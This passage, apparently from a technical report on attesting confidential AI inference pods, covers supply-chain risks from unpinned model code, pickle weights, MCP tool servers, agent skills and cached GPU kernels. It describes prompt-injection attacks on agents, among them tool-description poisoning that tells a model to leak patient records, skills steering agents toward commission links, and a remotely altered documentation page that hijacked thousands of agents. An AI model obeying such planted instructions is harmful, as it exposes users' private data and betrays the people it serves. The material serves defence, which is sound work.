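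When a model repository refers to code in a second repository, the second needs its own pin. A commit fixes only the files in its own repository, and an auto_map entry can hold a repository name and a class name but not a commit. The faulty line behind CVE-2025-66448, which the security company Corgea reproduces in its copy of the advisory, passed only those two names to the loader. Pinning the first repository to a commit would have fixed the reference, but the second repository's owner could still have changed the code.

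vLLM's code revision option can pin code in a second repository, but it holds a single value, so it can't pin two further repositories with separate histories. The custom code may also download more files by itself. In the Hugging Face repositories, the security scanner Bandit flagged 3,803 unsafe downloads from the site, a warning it gives when code doesn't pin a revision. An operator can avoid such chains by copying all the necessary files into one folder, changing the references to point there, and pinning every file in it.

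### Weight files that can run code

In some formats, the weight file itself can contain a program. PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Some of the instructions import and call functions, which lets pickle rebuild almost any Python object but also lets whoever made the file run almost any function on the machine that loads it. The trust_remote_code switch does not prevent this, because it controls the repository's Python modules, not how PyTorch reads weights.

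In 2022, Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a safer format that contains only the weight values, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. Many publishers still use pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, often next to a safetensors copy of the same model.

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked calls to any function outside a short approved list when it loads a pickle file. The list omits functions that some legitimate models need. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader could not load, and some libraries turn the restriction off for this reason. PickleBall instead analyses a library's source code to determine which functions its models need. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

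By default, vLLM loads safetensors files if the repository has them and otherwise falls back to PyTorch's pickle-based format. The publisher of an unpinned repository can therefore make vLLM use pickle by removing the safetensors files. The operator can prevent this by specifying safetensors in the start command, where a verifier can see it.

For attestation, which files are pinned matters more than their format. A digest of a pickle file covers the program inside it, so an auditor can examine exactly what will run. Digests of safetensors files cover only numbers, so the Python code next to them can change without affecting the digests. One threat that Siddiq and colleagues describe is a copy of a trusted model with only the code changed. Its weights have the same digests as the original's, so a verifier who checked only those would conclude that the pod was running the trusted model.

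Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, but scanning is a poor substitute for pins. Siddiq and colleagues tried four scanning tools of the kind Hugging Face uses, and none flagged anything in the Python code that runs when a model loads. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the tools mainly scan for malicious content in files such as pickles. A broader search with malware signatures produced matches, but these were mostly for file formats and signs of virtual machines, and there was no clear evidence of malware.

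### Merging the code instead

The main argument for remote code is that users can run a new kind of model on the day its developers publish it, without having to write the model's code themselves or wait for someone to add it to a library. Demand rises when major models appear. Developers created 4,898 repositories with custom code on Hugging Face in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.

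The alternative is to merge the model's code into Transformers or vLLM. The code then comes with the library, and if the library is in the image, the image digest covers both. Many of the developers in the study wanted this, mostly because they would no longer need the trust switch. Transformers already includes code for many model designs, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5.

Merging takes time because someone has to review the code. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* says that contributions written by AI agents are overwhelming the project and that its capacity to review them is the bottleneck. It asks first-time contributors not to use agents for now.

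Merged code may also depend on the model's repository. vLLM had its own implementation of Kimi K2.5, but it still loaded the image-preparation component from the model's repository, which is how the implementation became part of CVE-2026-27893. A verifier should therefore check whether a supported model still loads any components from elsewhere.

An operator who can't wait for a merge can review the model's Python files and copy them into the image. Transformers and vLLM both let a program register new model classes, so the server can use the copy in the image without looking up auto_map. The pod then downloads only the weights and other data files, and checks them against digests in the image. Someone has to maintain the copy like any other pin, and also review each of the publisher's bug fixes before adding it.

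## Tool plugins and skill files downloaded by an agent

Once the model is running, the hospital's pod starts its agent. The start script names everything the pod downloads up to this point, but the agent can download more code on its own hours later, in response to a doctor's request. Some of this code is tool plugins, programs that give the agent new operations such as searching a database. The rest is skills, which contain instructions for doing a job, often with tools the agent already has.

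### Tool servers inside the pod

The usual standard for plugins is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Under MCP, each tool comes with a server, a program that lists the tool's operations and carries them out for any agent that supports the protocol.

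A local MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent's configuration contains a launch command for each server, and the command often calls a package runner, such as npx for JavaScript or uvx for Python, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. If the hospital's agent has a plugin that reads laboratory reports, the command might be "npx -y lab-report-server". The launch then goes as follows:

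1. The agent starts npx as a child process.
2. npx looks for the package in its cache. A newly started pod has an empty cache, so npx asks the npm registry, JavaScript's counterpart to PyPI. The command names no version, so npx gets the one that the publisher has marked as the latest.
3. npx downloads the package and its dependencies and starts the server.
4. The agent asks the server for its tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in plain language and the inputs it accepts.
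5. The agent passes the descriptions to the model, which uses them to decide when to call a tool.

If the image contains a configuration that starts a tool server with npx, the launch evidence covers npx and the package's name but not the package itself, as with a pip command that gives only a package name. The publisher can therefore change both the code that runs inside the encrypted memory and the tool descriptions that the model reads. Adding a version number to the command wouldn't pin the package's dependencies. For the launch evidence to cover the server, the operator can install it from a lock file with hashes while building the image and have the configuration start the installed copy.

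The configuration isn't always in the image. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a project folder's configuration file approve every MCP server it listed, so opening a malicious project was enough to start the attacker's server. Anthropic has fixed it (CVE-2025-59536), but according to the paper, every current agent program keeps its configuration in ordinary files. If the hospital's agent reads its list of servers from the shared disk, the attestation evidence doesn't even establish the servers' names.

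### Tool servers outside the pod

A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's machine, so none of its code enters the pod. The agent connects to the server's web address and receives the tool descriptions. Whenever the model calls a tool, the agent sends a request and gets a result back.

A malicious remote server can't read the memory or files of the hospital's pod, though a malicious local server could. But whatever the model puts in a request, such as a patient's name and test results, leaves the encrypted memory and reaches a machine whose operator can read it. The pod's attestation covers the agent program that sends the request, and the server's address if that is in the image, but not what the server does with the data.

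Agents may treat the text of tool descriptions as instructions, according to *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues from the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia. The study cites earlier work on tool poisoning, in which a description contains malicious instructions, and on servers that change a description after the user has started to rely on it. A new description of the laboratory tool could tell the model to attach the patient's full record to every request. The image digest, the policy and the server's address would stay the same.

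The operator can pin tool descriptions by putting a hash of the approved tool list in the image. The agent program would then check each list it receives against this hash before the model reads it. It would have to repeat the check during a session, because MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed. The server could still change its behaviour without changing its descriptions. To cover the server's code as well, the server's operator would have to run it in a second confidential VM and give the agent attestation evidence for that VM. This evidence would have the same gaps for code that the second VM loads after launch.

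### What a skill contains and when it loads

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard two months later. Several dozen agent products have adopted it, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Unlike an MCP server, a skill can be made without programming by anyone who can write a page of instructions.

The only required file is SKILL.md. It starts with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description, and the rest is instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. Suppose the hospital's agent has downloaded a skill that turns PDF reports into tables. Its parts load in stages:

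1. **Metadata.** At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any message from a user.
2. **Instructions.** When a doctor asks for a table, the model compares the request with the descriptions. If it judges that the skill fits, the agent reads all of SKILL.md into the model's context.
3. **Other files in the folder.** The instructions may refer to further documents, which the agent reads as needed, or to a script, which it runs through the shell. The model receives the script's output but never its source code.
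4. **Material from outside.** The script may install packages, and the instructions may send the agent to a web page or a data file.

Because the model doesn't read the script, it can't notice that the script is malicious. Li and colleagues report a demonstration from December 2025 in which researchers disguised ransomware as a skill for making GIF images. The bundled script downloaded the ransomware, encrypted the user's files, and returned normal output to the agent. Some agents can run code before the model reads the skill's instructions. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists a notation for shell commands that run as soon as the skill loads.

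The header may also list the tools a skill is allowed to use, but the standard doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code applies it, whereas Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. A verifier who reads the header therefore also has to know which agent program the image contains.

Users typically approve a skill once, at installation. According to Li and colleagues, this approval belongs to the skill's identity and not to a hash of its contents, so a later version inherits it. Even if an agent did check a hash of the whole folder, much of what the skill brings in would escape the check:

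| Part of the skill | Does a hash of the folder fix it? |
|---|---|
| Name, description and instructions | The text, but not what the model does with it |
| Bundled scripts | Yes |
| Packages that the scripts install | Only if the folder also lists their hashes |
| Web pages and data that the skill fetches | No |
| Changes that the skill makes to the agent's own settings | No |

Changes to the agent's settings can outlast the skill that made them. Many agents read standing instructions at startup from files such as AGENTS.md, and a skill that can write to the disk can add to them. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a skill called project-init that wrote a startup command into Claude Code's settings. Each later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. A verifier who checked only the hashes of the installed skills would miss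 the added command.

### SafeDep's demonstration

In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated how a skill can pass a review and later run malicious code. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a skill named helpful-formatter, which tells the agent to format files by running a short Python script with uv. A comment at the top of the script, in Python's standard PEP 723 format, lists halo4 as the only package the script needs and gives no version.

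When the agent runs the script, uv reads the comment, creates a temporary environment, downloads the latest halo4 from PyPI and runs the script. A reviewer who examines the skill when it comes out finds a harmless script and package. Later, the attacker publishes a malicious version of halo4, which runs the next time an agent uses the skill. A copy in uv's cache might delay this, but a freshly started pod has no cached copy. Li and colleagues point out that no reviewer could have caught the attack, because the malicious code didn't exist at the time of the review.

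Building the skill into the image would not protect the hospital, because the launch evidence would then cover the script and its comment but not halo4. The timing is also worse than for packages the pod installs at startup, because the pod could run for weeks, pass attestation every morning, and install the malicious version one afternoon when a doctor asks for a formatted file.

SafeDep doesn't regard this as a flaw in uv or PEP 723, because the standard recommends pinning versions but leaves the choice to the author. SafeDep advises authors to pin, and uv can write a lock file with hashes for a single script. Li and colleagues say that pins and lock files would close this route with almost no extra work for the author. This helps when the author is honest, but in SafeDep's scenario the author is the attacker and omits the version on purpose, so the operator has to enforce the rule, for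 example by making the agent reject any skill whose scripts install packages without hashes.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers didn't need anything so subtle on ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw's skills. Until early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and nobody reviewed the uploads. The security company Koi audited the marketplace and named the largest campaign ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) and Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, from a Chinese security company's response team, are the two main investigations. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covers several marketplaces, and *ClawdPwned* is a separate audit of ClawHub. Their counts differ widely:

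| Source | Date | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341, of which 335 from one campaign |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's history, including removed skills | At least 1,184 |
| Koi, updated | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 2026 | 3,984, from major marketplaces | 76 confirmed payloads |
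| *ClawdPwned* | 2026 | 2,556 | 49 "likely malicious" |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 206, by the registry's automated verdict |

The figures differ partly because Antiy CERT included skills that ClawHub had already removed, while Koi counted those it found on the marketplace. The dates of collection also matter. Antiy CERT traces the start of the mass uploads to 31 January, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, so an audit that collected its skills a few days earlier would have missed nearly all of them. The automated review that produced the figure of 206 took place after the marketplace had begun screening and removing skills. It rated another 25,504 skills "suspicious", and Koc and colleagues warn against using its verdicts to estimate how common malicious skills are.

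The counts also reflect a few prolific attackers more than the marketplace as a whole. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages that Antiy CERT counted.

Most ClawHavoc skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers. Their instructions listed a helper program to install under "Prerequisites". On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan. On macOS it was a command to paste into the terminal, which installed a program that steals passwords. Neither would have worked in the hospital's pod, which runs Linux.

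Koi found two skills that contained working code for searching a prediction market and, around line 180, a command that downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server. The script ran whenever someone used the search, and it opened a remote shell. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, where OpenClaw keeps its passwords for paid AI services, to an outside address. These techniques need only a shell or a file in a predictable place.

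ClawHub began to screen skills after these reports, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One had 22 megabytes of padding after the malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. Another, money-radar, gave financial advice. Each time an agent used it, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the agent's advice at any time without modifying the skill.

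Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove existing copies. Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign on another marketplace, skills.sh, in which a malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms took the listings down within twelve hours of learning about them, but the skill stayed on users' machines and in other repositories. As in the LiteLLM attack, the hospital could not have told from the launch evidence whether its pod had a copy.

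### How well scanners detect them

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners in twelve configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and generated most of the others with a language model, keeping only those that misbehaved when a real coding agent ran them in a sandbox.

The best scanner, Sentry's, uses a language model. It detected 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones. If ClawHub's skills resemble the harmless ones in the test, that error rate would mean nearly 16,000 false alarms across the marketplace. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, flagged only four harmless skills but missed 78% of the malicious ones. Its detection rate was 66 percentage points higher on the skills from ClawHub alone, because most of those lead to conventional malware that antivirus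 programs recognise.

Most scanners did worse when the attack was in the instructions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard detected about 99% of attacks that involved code and 75% of those written entirely as instructions. It detected 36% of attacks whose instructions slipped biased or false content into the agent's answers. A hospital might worry about that attack most, since a summary that leaves out a drug allergy can do harm without any data leaving the pod.

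A scanner can't detect malicious instructions that are written after it runs. In June 2026, Air Security got a skill through review in a community repository and advertised it on Instagram. The skill directed agents to a documentation page that the company's researchers controlled. After agents had installed the skill, the researchers added malicious instructions to the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Li and colleagues report that every scanner applied to the skill had cleared it. In a wider search, Air Security found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills refer to at least one outside source of instructions that could change in the same way.

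### What a hash of instructions leaves open

In principle, operators can handle changes to pages and packages by adding more pins. The instructions are a harder problem. Changing one sentence in SKILL.md can change which commands the agent runs, which records it opens and where it sends the results, even though the file isn't executable.

A hash can confirm that the pod loaded the same text that an auditor read. For a script, that is most of what the auditor needs, because a script generally does the same thing given the same input and environment, and the auditor can trace what it does. The effect of instructions in a skill file also depends on the model, the doctor's request and everything else in the model's context. It usually depends on chance too, since models normally generate text partly at random.

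In Guo and colleagues' sandbox runs, malicious skills did not always make the agent behave maliciously. Of the skills they generated with malicious code, 94.5% did what the researchers intended. Of those with malicious instructions, 75.8% did, and the figure fell to 62.5% when the instructions were in hidden comments or invisible characters. The researchers had to use a second language model to judge whether the instruction attacks had worked, because these attacks often produced no telltale file or network connection to check.

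Pinning the model's weights removes one source of variation. An auditor would still need a way to predict from the text what the model will do for every request a doctor might make, which Li and colleagues list as an open research problem. Testing helps somewhat. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent try out skills in a sandbox and gave the observations to a language model judging whether each skill was malicious. The judging model's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, rose from 0.70 to 0.85. However, the researchers caution that one run doesn't cover everything a skill can do, since the agent decides which actions to try.

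It is also hard to separate skills from other text the model reads. A sentence in a web page or a referral letter has the same effect as a line in SKILL.md if the model follows it. A complete record of the instructions that shaped the agent's behaviour would therefore have to include every text the model read, including patient notes. An outside verifier has no expected hash for a patient note and shouldn't be able to read it.

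### Code that the model writes

Agents also write their own programs. If a doctor asks for a chart of a patient's kidney function over three years, the agent may write twenty lines of Python, run them and delete the file. Nobody can supply an expected hash for this program, because it didn't exist until the doctor asked, and the same request an hour later may produce a different program.

*The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) explains that OpenClaw relies almost entirely on one general tool, which executes shell commands. A skill's author can write a command into the instructions instead of building a separate tool. The model then adapts the command to the task, so even a pinned skill leads to commands that no auditor has seen.

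The pod could hash each program before running it, but the hash would match nothing on the verifier's list. The hash would be useful only if the operator also kept the program, so that an investigator could later confirm which code had run. The saved programs might contain patient data, which the operator would have to protect. Some programs are never saved as files, because the agent can pass a few lines of code directly to Python on the command line.

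Attestation is more useful for the environment where such code runs. The image can include a sandbox that gives model-written programs the data for one task and withholds keys, other patients' records and the network. The hospital still wouldn't know which program drew the chart, but it would know what the program could reach. The sandbox can't ensure that the chart is right. It must be part of the measured software, because the skill format doesn't guarantee a sandbox. Li and colleagues report that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service and, by default, with the user's full privileges in Claude Code.

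### Signatures, lock files and load-time logs

Signing would at least show where a skill came from. Janus and Simpson reported in June 2026 that skills had no cryptographic signatures, and signing was still a proposal in ClawHub's own plans at the end of May. Janus and Simpson argue that a signature should cover the whole package, including its scripts. *Supply Chain Compromise*, from the security foundation OWASP, recommends signing a digest of SKILL.md and every file the skill declares. The agent program should then refuse to read undeclared files in the skill's folder, because an attacker could add one without breaking the signature.

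To cover signature checking with attestation, the operator would put the publisher's public key and the checking program in the image. The evidence would then show whose skills the agent accepts, but not which ones it has loaded, as with signed images in C8s. A signature prevents a marketplace or mirror from altering a skill undetected, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. Air Security's skill would have kept a valid signature throughout the attack, because its files never changed. To deal with stolen keys and bad releases, OWASP recommends that agents check a revocation list each time they load a skill. This check might have stopped agents from loading the copies left over from the July campaign.

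A lock file in the image is stricter, because it pins each permitted skill and all the packages its scripts install. The operator can copy outside documentation into the skill's folder and pin it too, but this doesn't work for live data such as money-radar's product list. The lock file also has to change with every update. Li and colleagues see a similar problem for users, who would have to approve every update if approval applied only to one version. They suggest asking again only when the changes exceed some threshold. That may suit an ordinary user, but it is a weak rule for a verifier, since a single added sentence can redirect the agent.

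The third option is to let the agent load new skills but record each one. A program in the image would hash each skill folder, extend a measurement register with the result, and only then let the model read the skill. Before sending a patient's notes, the hospital could request fresh evidence and look up each hash in a catalogue of reviewed skills. It would have to repeat this check often, because the log doesn't stop the agent from loading another skill a minute later.

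The log is complete only if every skill passes through the program that hashes it. An agent with a general shell tool can download a folder of instructions and read them without using the official loader, or change a skill after the program has recorded its hash. Truong-Le and colleagues cite an attack in which malicious instructions induced an agent to insert code into a harmless skill. The proposed defence was to make the skill folder read-only.

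### Agents that acquire tools as they work

The main objection to fixing the list of tools in the image is that it makes agents less useful, because they are useful partly for their ability to acquire tools during a task. Koi's report describes an OpenClaw agent whose owner set it up to help with security research, and which regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. Janus and Simpson attribute much of OpenClaw's popularity to its flexibility and autonomy.

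How restrictive it is to fix an agent's skills in the image depends on the agent's work. An assistant that summarises notes and reads laboratory reports needs a few skills that rarely change, so the hospital loses little by fixing them. The restriction is much greater for a research assistant that has to handle a new file format every week.

For agents in between, the operator can combine a signature with a log. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, reviews skills and signs the ones it accepts, and the image contains the reviewer's key instead of a list of digests. The agent can add any signed skill while it works, and the log records which ones it added. The reviewer can refuse skills that install packages without hashes or take instructions from outside pages, which would have kept out SafeDep's skill and Air Security's. OWASP cites similar advice from the security company Trail of Bits,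 which got past several marketplace scanners in under an hour and recommends an internal marketplace with pinned versions. However, the agent has to wait for a person to review any new skill it needs.

If the hospital can't accept that wait, it can divide the work between two agents. The first handles patient notes and has a fixed set of skills. The second can install anything but never receives patient data, and it passes back only results, which the first agent treats as untrusted text. The first agent's model still reads those results, so the security of this arrangement depends on how reliably the agent treats them as untrusted.

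## GPU kernels downloaded or compiled at startup

The hospital's agent relies on a model that runs on a GPU, and much of the GPU code doesn't exist until the inference server starts. The server is a Python program that runs on the main processor. For each step of the model's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices, it starts a GPU kernel, which many GPU threads execute in parallel. (GPU kernels are unrelated to the Linux kernel, which the launch measurement covers.) These kernels process every patient note as numbers, so an attacker who replaces a kernel can change the model's answers and may be able to read the data.

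Developers can't easily compile every kernel in advance, because a compiled kernel suits only certain GPUs, tensor shapes and library versions. Machine code differs between makes and generations of GPU. The fastest code also depends on the shapes of the tensors, the arrays of numbers that the model processes. For example, a kernel for exactly eight tokens at a time can be faster than one that accepts any number. vLLM's developers warn that its compiled kernels can be incompatible even with the right version of PyTorch, if that copy of PyTorch was built with different settings.

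If the server compiles kernels when it starts, one image can run under all these conditions. But the image digest can't cover the compiled kernels, because they aren't in the image.

### A cold start

In *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, Govedič, Zou and colleagues distinguish a cold start, when vLLM compiles the model and saves the results, from a warm start, when it loads them from a cache. vLLM's *torch.compile integration* follows a cold start of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta:

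1. vLLM passes the model's Python code to torch.compile, PyTorch's JIT compiler. The compiler's front end, TorchDynamo, traces the function that computes the model's output and records the tensor operations as a graph.
2. vLLM derives the name of a cache directory from its own settings, PyTorch's settings and the source files that TorchDynamo traced.
3. vLLM cuts the graph at each attention operation, where the model relates tokens to one another. This leaves 17 pieces, but the 15 in the middle are identical, so only three need compiling.
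4. The compiler's back end, TorchInductor, generates code for each of the three. Some of this code is in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels with its own compiler, which produces machine code for the GPU in the pod.

Other kernels come from FlashInfer, a library for language-model servers. Nvidia describes FlashInfer's attention code as a customisable template that JIT compilation adapts to different settings. According to FlashInfer's *Installation* page, the core package compiles or downloads kernels when a program first uses them. In a startup log from the vLLM forum thread *Ahead of time compilation of "CUDA Kernels"?*, Nvidia's compiler nvcc builds the code that picks the model's next token, and the result is saved in a folder named after FlashInfer's version and the GPU's generation.

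Before it accepts requests, the vLLM server also runs two dummy steps, one that processes short prompts and one that generates tokens, so that Triton compiles the kernels real requests will need. vLLM can also time FlashInfer's alternative versions of an operation and save the results, so that later calls use the fastest.

### A warm start

When the server restarts with the cache in place, vLLM works out the cache directory's name and loads the compiled pieces from it, skipping TorchInductor. If any traced source file has changed, the name is different and vLLM compiles again. vLLM treats the cache as usually safe to use, meaning that the kernels fit the model and its settings.

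This guarantee is much weaker than that of an image digest, which depends on the contents of the files. The directory's name depends only on the inputs to the compilation, so someone who can write to the cache can replace a compiled file without changing the name, and vLLM will load the replacement.

Triton's own cache has the same weakness. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) explains that Triton looks in its cache before compiling a kernel. If it finds a kernel with the right signature and arguments, it loads it without any further check. "Signature" here means the form of the function's inputs, not a cryptographic signature.

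### What the launch evidence implies about each kernel

The pod can get a kernel for the hospital's GPU by compiling it, downloading it, or loading it from a cache written by another machine or during an earlier startup.

| Source of the kernel | What the launch evidence fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled in the pod from source in the image | The source and the compiler, if nothing replaces them after launch | The exact bytes of the kernel |
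| Downloaded as a finished binary | The program that downloads it | The binary, unless measured content contains its digest |
| Loaded from a cache on a shared disk | The program that loads it | Every file in the cache |

A verifier can trace a kernel to the launch evidence only if the kernel was compiled in the pod. The verifier has no expected hash for such a kernel, but knows which compiler and source code produced it.

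In the example pod, several things could break this link. The start script installs unpinned packages, which might replace PyTorch or Triton before they compile anything. TorchDynamo traces the model's own Python code, so if that code comes from an unpinned model repository, its publisher can influence what the kernels do. An environment variable can make Triton use a different Python module to manage its cache. If the operator builds vLLM from source at startup, the build also downloads the code for CUTLASS, a library of matrix kernels, from GitHub.

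Two uncompromised machines can compile different kernels from identical inputs. If the operator asks vLLM to compile for particular batch sizes, PyTorch times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. In vLLM's example, the two fastest versions of one matrix multiplication took 0.0130 and 0.0134 milliseconds, so a slight disturbance could change which one PyTorch keeps. vLLM leaves this timing off by default because it can take minutes. If an operator turns it on, an auditor who repeats the compilation can't expect to get the same files.

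Operators can reduce late compilation by turning off torch.compile with the option "--enforce-eager", which a verifier can see in the start command. This makes the model slower. Govedič and colleagues cite average speedups of 1.8 to 2 times from torch.compile on more than 80 models in PyTorch's own benchmark, although the benefit in vLLM may differ because vLLM already has many hand-written kernels. Even with torch.compile off, Triton still compiles kernels that other parts of vLLM use.

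### Putting FlashInfer's binaries in the image

vLLM now recommends precompiled binaries for FlashInfer. Its installation guide tells users to run "vllm download-kernels" after every installation or upgrade, and when they build their own container images. Without this step, vLLM downloads and compiles kernels at startup and logs a warning. This can take several minutes on Nvidia's Hopper and newer GPUs, especially Blackwell.

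vLLM recommends the command for speed, but for attestation it matters a great deal where the operator runs it. If it runs while the operator builds the image, the binaries are in the image layers and the image digest covers them. If it runs in the start script, straight after "pip install vllm", the launch evidence covers the command and nothing that it downloads.

FlashInfer distributes the binaries in two packages. The flashinfer-cubin package contains machine code for every supported type of GPU, and FlashInfer's file for version 0.6.12 is 447.5 megabytes. The flashinfer-jit-cache package supplies prebuilt versions of kernels that FlashInfer would otherwise compile, and the operator has to choose the build for the right CUDA version. An operator who doesn't want the packages in the image can pin their hashes, as with any other Python wheels. Because flashinfer-jit-cache is only a shim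 that installs separate packages for each GPU architecture, the list of hashes must include those packages too.

FlashInfer won't start if the binaries belong to a different version of the library. This prevents accidental mismatches after an upgrade, but a matching version number doesn't show that a file is the one FlashInfer published. The download address may also be configurable. In an older version of vLLM, the binaries came from an Nvidia server unless an environment variable specified another address.

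An image with both packages may still compile some kernels at startup, because FlashInfer promises only that "most kernels" will be ready. If PyTorch was built for a CUDA version before 12.9, vLLM's command installs only flashinfer-cubin, because FlashInfer doesn't publish the other package for those versions. An operator can check for gaps while building the image by running a command in FlashInfer's *Command Line Interface* that lists uncompiled modules.

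A stricter operator could leave out both nvcc and flashinfer-cubin. vLLM then treats FlashInfer as unavailable, so the server never compiles or downloads FlashInfer kernels, but it probably runs somewhat slower.

Besides FlashInfer, containers can download kernels from Hugging Face through the "kernels" package, which made one of the Transformers flaws exploitable. Hugging Face's *Kernels documentation* describes a command that locks kernels to particular revisions and another that verifies a kernel's signature. Both would be useful in a measured start script, provided the lock file is in the image.

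When an image includes the FlashInfer kernels as finished binaries, the image digest fixes every byte of them, which gives a verifier more exact evidence than it would have for kernels compiled in the pod. But the binaries are harder to audit because they are machine code. To learn what they do, an auditor needs the source and a way to rebuild them. An operator who compiles FlashInfer from source while building the image can provide both.

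### Sharing caches between servers

vLLM's *Security* is blunt about caches. vLLM assumes that its cache directories are private and trusted, and it loads their contents without a cryptographic check. Some of the file formats can contain code, so anyone who can write to a cache may be able to crash the server or run any program they like in it. vLLM tells users not to mount a cache from untrusted storage and to treat the directory with the same care as the vLLM installation itself.

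vLLM's developers encourage people to share caches. The torch.compile documentation suggests copying the whole cache directory to save compilation time when deploying the server. Govedič and colleagues call slow startup a "huge pain point" in clusters that add machines on demand, and they advise operators to generate the cache once and share it among all the machines.

The two recommendations are compatible, because vLLM allows copied caches from a trusted build pipeline. However, the operator decides what to trust, and the server loads a cache the same way whether it comes from a careful build pipeline or a stranger. The hospital can't tell from the launch evidence which of the two supplied it.

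The example pod uses a shared disk in the way vLLM warns against. To fix this, the operator has to know where all the caches are. By default, most are under "~/.cache/vllm", including TorchInductor's output, the Triton kernels, FlashInfer's timing results and downloaded files such as tokenizers. If the operator turns off the compilation cache, Triton still caches its kernels, but under "~/.triton/cache". In the forum log, FlashInfer saves its compiled kernels under "~/.cache/flashinfer". An operator who protects only vLLM's directory could therefore leave two others exposed.

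Red Hat is less certain than vLLM about the danger. It writes that the potential for outright exploitation of Triton's cache is unclear, but that the lack of checks gives ample opportunity for crashes and corrupted results. The two probably differ because Red Hat is writing only about compiled kernels, which run on the GPU. vLLM's cache also contains TorchInductor's output, which can include Python code that the server runs on the main processor, where it also handles the patient notes and any keys. vLLM's warning is therefore the relevant one for the hospital.

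### Red Hat's signed Triton cache

Red Hat has built an experimental extension that makes Triton check cryptographic signatures on cached kernels. It replaces the cache manager, the only part of Triton's cache that users can change. The cache manager finds a kernel's files and gives their locations to Triton's driver code, which loads them. The extension can't change the loading step, so it checks the signatures while it looks up the files.

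Red Hat demonstrates the process with a small program that adds two lists of numbers on an AMD GPU:

1. Clear Triton's cache and run the program, so that Triton compiles the kernel and saves it.
2. Test the compiled kernel and approve it for production.
3. Copy the kernel's files to a separate directory, update the file paths recorded there, and sign every file with a private key.
4. Configure the extension with the location of the signed directory and the matching public key.
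5. Delete the original from Triton's ordinary cache and run the program again. Triton now uses the signed copy and doesn't recompile.

To test the check, Red Hat replaced one of the signed files with 4,096 random bytes. The next run stopped with the error "Invalid signature". The damaged file contained the kernel's assembly code, so the check covers intermediate files as well as the finished binary.

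This shows that the extension detects damage to a signed file, but it doesn't cover everything in Triton's cache. The first run created three directories, and Red Hat signed only the one with the kernel. Others contain driver stubs, the small programs that load and start kernels. Triton doesn't load these stubs through the cache manager. An attacker with access to the disk might also be able to replace a signed file after its signature is checked but before it is loaded.

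The extension can't sign kernels as Triton compiles them. Triton records each file's location in a signed list, so moving a kernel to the signed directory would require changing the list and invalidate its signature. Someone therefore has to run the workload beforehand to produce all the necessary kernels. If the server later needs a missing kernel and the "fallback" setting is on, as in Red Hat's example, Triton compiles the kernel and saves it in the ordinary, unsigned cache. An attacker who can delete a signed kernel could then try to plant a replacement there. With fallback off, a missing kernel should cause an error, which is safer but makes the service less reliable.

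The biggest limitation for the hospital's pod is that vLLM and PyTorch keep their own caches. According to Red Hat, both frameworks take compiled kernels from Triton and load them with their own code. The extension can check a kernel the first time Triton runs, but after that the server reads it from vLLM's or PyTorch's cache without a signature check. The signed cache therefore suits programs that use Triton directly much better than it suits an inference server.

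Where the extension works, the operator can make the launch evidence cover it by including it in the image with its configuration and public key. The start script should also set the environment variable that enables the extension, because a host might otherwise drop it. As with signed skills, the evidence would then show whose kernels Triton accepts from the signed cache, but not which ones it has loaded.

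### Caches packaged as container images

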